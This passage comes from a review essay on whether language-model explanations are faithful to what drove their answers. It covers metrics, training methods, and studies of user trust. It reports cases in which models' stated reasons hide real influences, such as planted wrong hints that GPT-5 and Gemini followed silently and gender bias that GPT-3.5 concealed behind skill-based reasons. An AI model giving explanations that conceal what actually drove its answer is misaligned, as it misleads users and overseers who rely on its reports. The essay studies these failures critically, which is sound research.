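- *Span agreement* is the overlap between the words the model cites and those in a human's explanation or evidence. It is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both selections. If the model cites four words, the human selection has six, and three are the same, the score is 2 × 3 / 10 = 0.6.
- *Comprehensiveness* is the share of cases in which hiding the cited words changes the model's label. A high score means that the label depended on the evidence.
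- *Sufficiency* is the share of cases in which the label stays the same when the model sees only the cited words.

Span agreement is a proxy for plausibility here. Bilingual annotators also rated how convincing a sample of the explanations was, and their ratings had a fairly strong but far from perfect correlation with span agreement (0.67).

For Hindi inference questions, asking Qwen to explain in English raised span agreement from 0.417 to 0.467 but lowered comprehensiveness from 0.719 to 0.461. The evidence it cited was more like what a person would choose but mattered less to the answer. For Chinese fact-checking, explaining in English lowered span agreement from 0.255 to 0.198 and comprehensiveness from 0.931 to 0.500.

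Comprehensiveness fell in all 24 combinations of task, language and model, although the difference was statistically significant in only 19. Span agreement rose in 16 and fell in 8. Both measures therefore fell in a third of the combinations, which would not happen if explanations became less faithful only when they became more plausible. Explaining in English seems to weaken the link between evidence and answer whether or not the evidence becomes more human-like.

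Sufficiency rose in all 24 combinations, which complicates even this reading. Researchers normally count high sufficiency as a sign of faithfulness, but Banerjee and colleagues argue that when it rises while comprehensiveness falls, the model is citing a neat summary instead of the evidence it relied on. Alternatively, the input may contain several pieces of evidence, each enough for the answer, and the model may cite only one, which would make its explanation incomplete but not invented.

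One example from Banerjee and colleagues shows how hard the cases are to classify. In the Hindi text, it was raining, so a woman took an umbrella and left the house. Qwen's explanation in Hindi included both the rain and the umbrella, and hiding both changed the model's answer. Its explanation in English included only the rain, and hiding that did not change the answer. Banerjee and colleagues present this as a case of high span agreement and low comprehensiveness, but agreement fell from 0.67 to 0.50.

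Yeo and colleagues (2024) found a positive correlation between plausibility and faithfulness, though in a small sample. Neither their study nor the one by Banerjee and colleagues, which changed only the instructions, tests what happens when training rewards plausibility. Together, the two results are evidence against a general rule that one property must fall as the other rises.

### Training for faithfulness

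Agarwal and colleagues propose three ways to make explanations more faithful. Developers could fine-tune models (train them further) on specialist datasets in which the explanations follow correct reasoning. They could put examples of faithful explanations in the prompt. They could also use mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal parts, to link groups of neurons to steps in its reasoning.

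Fine-tuning a model on correct medical reasoning, as proposed, teaches it to write as a good doctor would, whether or not it reaches its diagnoses that way. This could make its explanations more plausible without making them more faithful. The underlying problem, as Cheah and colleagues point out, is that a faithful explanation depends on how a particular model makes its decisions, so nobody can write one set of correct explanations to train every model.

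The three Harvard researchers and Dan Ley tried versions of all three ideas in June 2024. They avoided the flaw by taking explanations that the models themselves had written and selecting those with the highest early-answering scores. They used these as examples in the prompt or as training data. Here are some of the results that Ley and colleagues report, each compared with the same model simply told to reason step by step:

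| Method | Model | Questions | Faithfulness score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in prompt | GPT-4 | Misconceptions | 0.04 → 0.11 | 90% → 82% |
| Examples in prompt | GPT-4 | Logic | 0.21 → 0.28 | 56% → 60% |
| Fine-tuning | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Logic | 0.40 → 0.51 | 47% → 45% |
| Fine-tuning | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Algebra | 0.64 → 0.64 | 60% → 58% |
| Fine-tuning | Llama 3 8B | Logic | 0.41 → 0.44 | 38% → 40% |

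The gains were small and didn't carry over reliably across models or question types. The accuracy figures have a margin of error of about five points, so most of those changes may be noise.

One control condition raises a more serious doubt. Llama's faithfulness score rose from 0.41 to 0.65 after fine-tuning on logic questions and correct answers, with no explanations. None of the models trained on selected explanations scored above 0.48 on those questions. Training on answers alone gives a model no examples of honest explanation, so the score probably rose for another reason, such as a change in how much the model needed its written steps.

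For the third idea, Ley and colleagues used activation editing, which changes a model's internal activity while it produces an answer. They looked for components of Llama whose activity predicted the faithfulness score and shifted that activity in the direction associated with high scores. They varied the number of components and the size of the shift, but found no significant improvement in faithfulness. The best settings also differed between datasets.

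Cheah and colleagues had more success by rewarding disclosure directly. They inserted either a random word or an opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", into each question. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models, rewarding each for mentioning an insertion that had changed its answer or leaving out one that hadn't. They measured phi-CCT, the correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and whether the model mentioned it.

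Training on inserted opinions raised scores from near zero to 0.664 for Llama3.1-8B and 0.607 for Qwen3-8B. Training on inserted random words raised them to 0.536 and 0.404. The skill also carried over to new datasets, where the top score was 0.691. The opinion scores need checking because the paper reports the same two numbers for a different task, in which the models only had to say whether an insertion had changed their answer.

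Cheah and colleagues taught models the second task with ordinary supervised training on yes-or-no answers, and the models became much better at detecting influence. But when asked to explain their answers, they still didn't mention the insertions that had influenced them. Recognising an influence and disclosing it appear to be separate skills, at least in these models.

Training a model to disclose one kind of insertion did little to make it disclose the other. Llama scored only 0.178 on opinions after training on random words, and training on opinions didn't help with random words. Qwen showed no comparable transfer in either direction. A model trained to disclose one kind of influence may therefore fail to disclose another, which matters because developers can't train on influences they haven't thought of.

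The high scores also depend on how many of the test's insertions are influential. Cheah and colleagues balanced their data so that half were. On that data, a model that mentioned 83% of influential insertions and 17% of the others would score 0.66. The same model would score only about 0.20 if 1.4% of insertions were influential, the rate that Siegel and colleagues found.

Before training, Cheah and colleagues labeled which insertions influenced the model's decisions, but they didn't update the labels as the model changed. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from the model's decisions shifting to match the old labels. Training also made explanations shorter, especially when the model mentioned no influence, which may leave readers with less context for judging the answer. The researchers didn't measure plausibility, so they can't say whether people would find the more faithful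 explanations less convincing.

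## What convincing explanations do to the people who rely on them

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the danger with an invented case. A doctor uses a language model, fine-tuned on old medical records, to predict a patient's risk of epilepsy. According to the explanation the model generates, the prediction is based on the patient's white blood cell count and serotonin level. This sounds medically sensible, so the doctor accepts the prediction without checking further. The model actually used the number of days since the patient's last visit, or the day of the week of the appointment, so the patient may get the wrong diagnosis or treatment.

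If the prediction is wrong, three more things must hold before the explanation can be blamed for the harm:

- The explanation hides what the model relied on.
- The doctor believes the explanation and trusts the prediction more because of it.
- Nothing else exposes the error, such as a further test or a colleague's opinion.

None of these is certain. Neurologists diagnose epilepsy mainly from a patient's history of seizures, so a careful doctor might find a blood count an odd basis for the prediction. The prediction could also be right, because people with undiagnosed seizures may see doctors more often. The gap between visits would then predict epilepsy fairly well at the hospital that supplied the records, but it might fail at a hospital with a different appointment system. With a faithful explanation, the doctor would have known of that risk.

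### Which uses need faithful explanations

The 2024 paper places healthcare, finance and law at one end of a scale, where explanations must be faithful because mistakes have serious consequences. At the other end are storytelling, creative work and education, where it prioritizes plausible explanations that keep users engaged.

The paper's teaching example doesn't fit this scale. A tutor's lesson on 5! explains the mathematics rather than the model, so it doesn't need to be faithful. Doctors also ask about the subject itself, such as why two drugs interact, and they need an accurate account of the drugs. But if the tutor marks down an essay for the student's dialect and cites its structure as the reason, the student needs the real reason, even though this is education.

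The need for faithfulness therefore depends on whether someone uses the explanation to learn about a subject or to judge the model's decision. An unfaithful explanation can do more harm when the stakes are higher. Agarwal and colleagues take a similar view, writing that the user's goals determine what makes an explanation valuable.

### Whether explanations hide what mattered

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps, each supported by a phrase copied from the question. The researchers blanked out one phrase at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed for 10% of the steps with GPT-5, 11% with Gemini and 12% with Claude. They took this as a sign that most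 of the stated steps had not driven the answer.

This test removes evidence from the question rather than a step from the reasoning, and exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. One describes a baby boy with recurrent bacterial infections, silver hair and abnormal white blood cells, which together suggest a rare inherited disorder. When the test blanks out "recurrent bacterial infections", the next sentence still mentions his hospital stays for bacterial infections. A doctor would probably give the same diagnosis and could still honestly cite the infections as a reason.

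Removing evidence lowered accuracy for all three models, although Afolabi and colleagues also report that it improved answers more often than it harmed them. For GPT-5, 31% of removals on questions it had first answered wrongly corrected the answer, while 5% of removals on questions it had first answered correctly spoiled it. Because GPT-5 had answered far more questions correctly than wrongly, an average removal across all 100 questions spoiled about 4.6 of its answers and corrected about 2.5. The correction rates also rest on very few questions, since GPT-5 had answered only 8 wrongly, Claude 14 and Gemini 11.

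The hint test gives stronger evidence of unfaithful explanations. When the researchers added a hint naming a wrong option, GPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in 51% of Claude's explanations and in none of GPT-5's or Gemini's. Claude followed the hint about 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned it. The explanations that omit the hint resemble the one in the epilepsy case, although a user who had written the hint would know it was there.

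A third test used three worked examples in which option B was always correct. The models wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. None of their explanations mentioned the position of the options, but position had almost no influence on their answers. The bias that Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 did not appear with these models and questions.

Five physicians and ten lay people rated three models' replies to 30 questions from a public medical forum, on scales from 1 to 5. The physicians' average ratings for medical accuracy were 4.03 for GPT-5, 3.65 for Claude and 3.49 for Gemini. The lay people's average ratings for trustworthiness were much closer together, at 3.98, 3.91 and 3.83. This suggests that lay people may miss differences in quality that physicians notice, though both panels were small. The ratings are not evidence about faithfulness, because the raters judged the medical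 advice and nobody had asked the models to explain how they arrived at it.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) compared the reasons models cited with what influenced their answers. They had GPT-4o list the facts in each question and rewrite the question with one fact removed or changed. They collected 50 responses to each version, which reduces the effect of random variation. They then measured how much each fact affected the answers and how often the explanations gave it as a reason. Their faithfulness score, like the phi-CCT, is the correlation between the two.

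| Model | Medical questions | Social bias questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) |

The ranges are 90% credible intervals. They are wide because each column is based on only 30 questions, and they overlap too much to rank these older models.

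One medical question was about the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old with signs of anorexia who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answers most, but its explanations never mentioned it. They always cited her vital signs, which had much less effect.

Researchers asked GPT-3.5 to compare a man and a woman applying for a nursing job, and it preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, it still preferred the woman 70% of the time, although she now had the other candidate's age and skills. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality but never gender. An employer who read one would have no reason to suspect bias.

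A model can score high on faithfulness and still leave harmful influences out of its explanations. GPT-3.5 scored highest on the social bias questions, yet its explanations hid social bias more often than GPT-4o's did. GPT-4o's explanations more often hid what looks like the effect of safety training. When asked whether a rich man or a low-income man was incompetent, GPT-4o answered that the question was too ambiguous. It often chose one of the men when the researchers removed the references to their wealth.

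### Whether explanations make people accept wrong answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high school graduates who would struggle to check an answer themselves. Each person saw eight hard physics, chemistry and maths problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for judging correctly whether each answer was right. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

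| What people saw with the problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Answer and a case for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Answer and arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

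People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and about the same number of wrong ones. For reasoning traces, then, the results don't support the abstract's claim that both traces and after-the-fact explanations "increase user acceptance of LLM predictions regardless of their correctness". The one-sided case raised acceptance of wrong answers by only about 4 percentage points, and each rate has a margin of error of about 10 points.

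The introduction goes further and reports that these explanations "significantly increased false trust" compared with no explanation. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong (the last column of the table). By that measure, false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation.

The study's significance tests compare each group only with the people who saw arguments on both sides. That group accepted significantly fewer wrong answers than people who saw a one-sided case (p = 0.017), but not significantly fewer than people who saw only the answer (p = 0.156). It was significantly more accurate overall than the answer-only group (p = 0.032). According to the abstract, seeing both sides was the only condition that genuinely improved people's judgment, yet people who saw the full reasoning were just as accurate, at about 60%. The study gives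 some evidence that a one-sided case is riskier than a balanced one, but it doesn't show that people would be safer with no explanation.

Other studies do find that explanations can make people too trusting. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, including its wrong ones, and that inconsistencies in the explanations could reduce this overreliance. Readers of an explanation without inconsistencies would not have that warning sign. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations from language models made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

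### Trusting an answer and believing its explanation

Accepting a wrong answer is different from believing an unfaithful explanation. If a model makes an algebra mistake and shows its working faithfully, a reader who can't spot the mistake might accept the wrong answer because of a faithful explanation. Another reader might believe invented working for a correct answer and come to no harm. The main results from Palod and colleagues concern acceptance of wrong answers. The epilepsy case also requires the doctor to believe a false account of how the model made its prediction.

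Another of their questions comes closer to measuring that belief. After each problem, participants reported whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes 83.0% of the time for the one-sided case and 56.5% of the time for the full reasoning. But a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written the one-sided case from just the problem and the answer, with no information about how DeepSeek-R1 had solved the problem. Many participants therefore felt they understood a process that the text could not have described.

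Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, directly tested how well people understand a model's reasoning. They deleted one sentence at a time from the model's reasoning on simple maths problems and recorded whether a later sentence changed. They then showed 80 people the later sentence and four earlier ones, and asked them to choose the one whose removal had changed it. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

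The result is striking, but the task was strange. In one example, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", not the one that gave the length of a sprint. Removing it changed how the model started its next sentence, which doesn't mean that the final answer would have changed. People are evidently poor at predicting how a model's wording depends on earlier wording, but they may be better at recognising which facts its answer depends on.

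Sharma and colleagues (2024), cited by Palod and colleagues, found in *Why Would You Suggest That?* that when people saw each response on its own, they rated those with unfaithful explanations as no less trustworthy than those with genuine ones.

### What can expose the error

A doctor can compare a prediction with her own judgment, but this check may fail. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Adding visual explanations did not remove the effect. The experiment resembles the epilepsy case, although its explanations were not a language model's account of itself.

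Cited sources give doctors another way to check an AI system's answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI system's answers with cited sources. They judged whether the sources supported each answer and could then change their own. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

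The sources helped less when the system was wrong and the physician had been right. In these cases, physicians kept their own answer 23 of 25 times when they thought no source supported the system's answer, but only 8 of 23 times when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and some physicians may have judged the sources favourably because the system's answer had already persuaded them. Still, physicians can at least read a cited source, while they have no comparable way to check a model's statement that it relied on a blood count.

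### Explanations as arguments to weigh

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging self-explanations by whether they help people make better decisions, a quality they call *actionability*. In their view, a decision-maker should treat a self-explanation as an argument to examine rather than a report of how the model reached its conclusion. For example, a medical model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. Researchers could then compare decisions made with and without the explanations, measuring accuracy, time, workload and how often people overrule a correct answer.

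Their opinion paper reports no experiment. The closest test is the two-sided condition in the study by Palod and colleagues, where people who saw arguments on both sides judged answers more accurately than with no explanation. Those arguments didn't have to describe DeepSeek-R1's reasoning to be useful.

Herrewijnen and colleagues nevertheless warn that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon." This fits poorly with their proposal, because an argument can be sound even if it played no part in the model's decision. A doctor who reads that a patient's blood count is abnormal can check the result and decide how much it matters for epilepsy without knowing whether the model used it. The warning does apply if she takes the blood count as a reason to trust the model's risk score, because the score may rest on something else.

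Treating explanations as arguments also doesn't remove the danger of selective evidence. In the nursing example, GPT-3.5 could cite accurate facts about each candidate's age and skills, and an employer could check them all. But the model emphasised different facts when the genders changed, so an employer who weighed only those facts could still make a decision shaped by gender.
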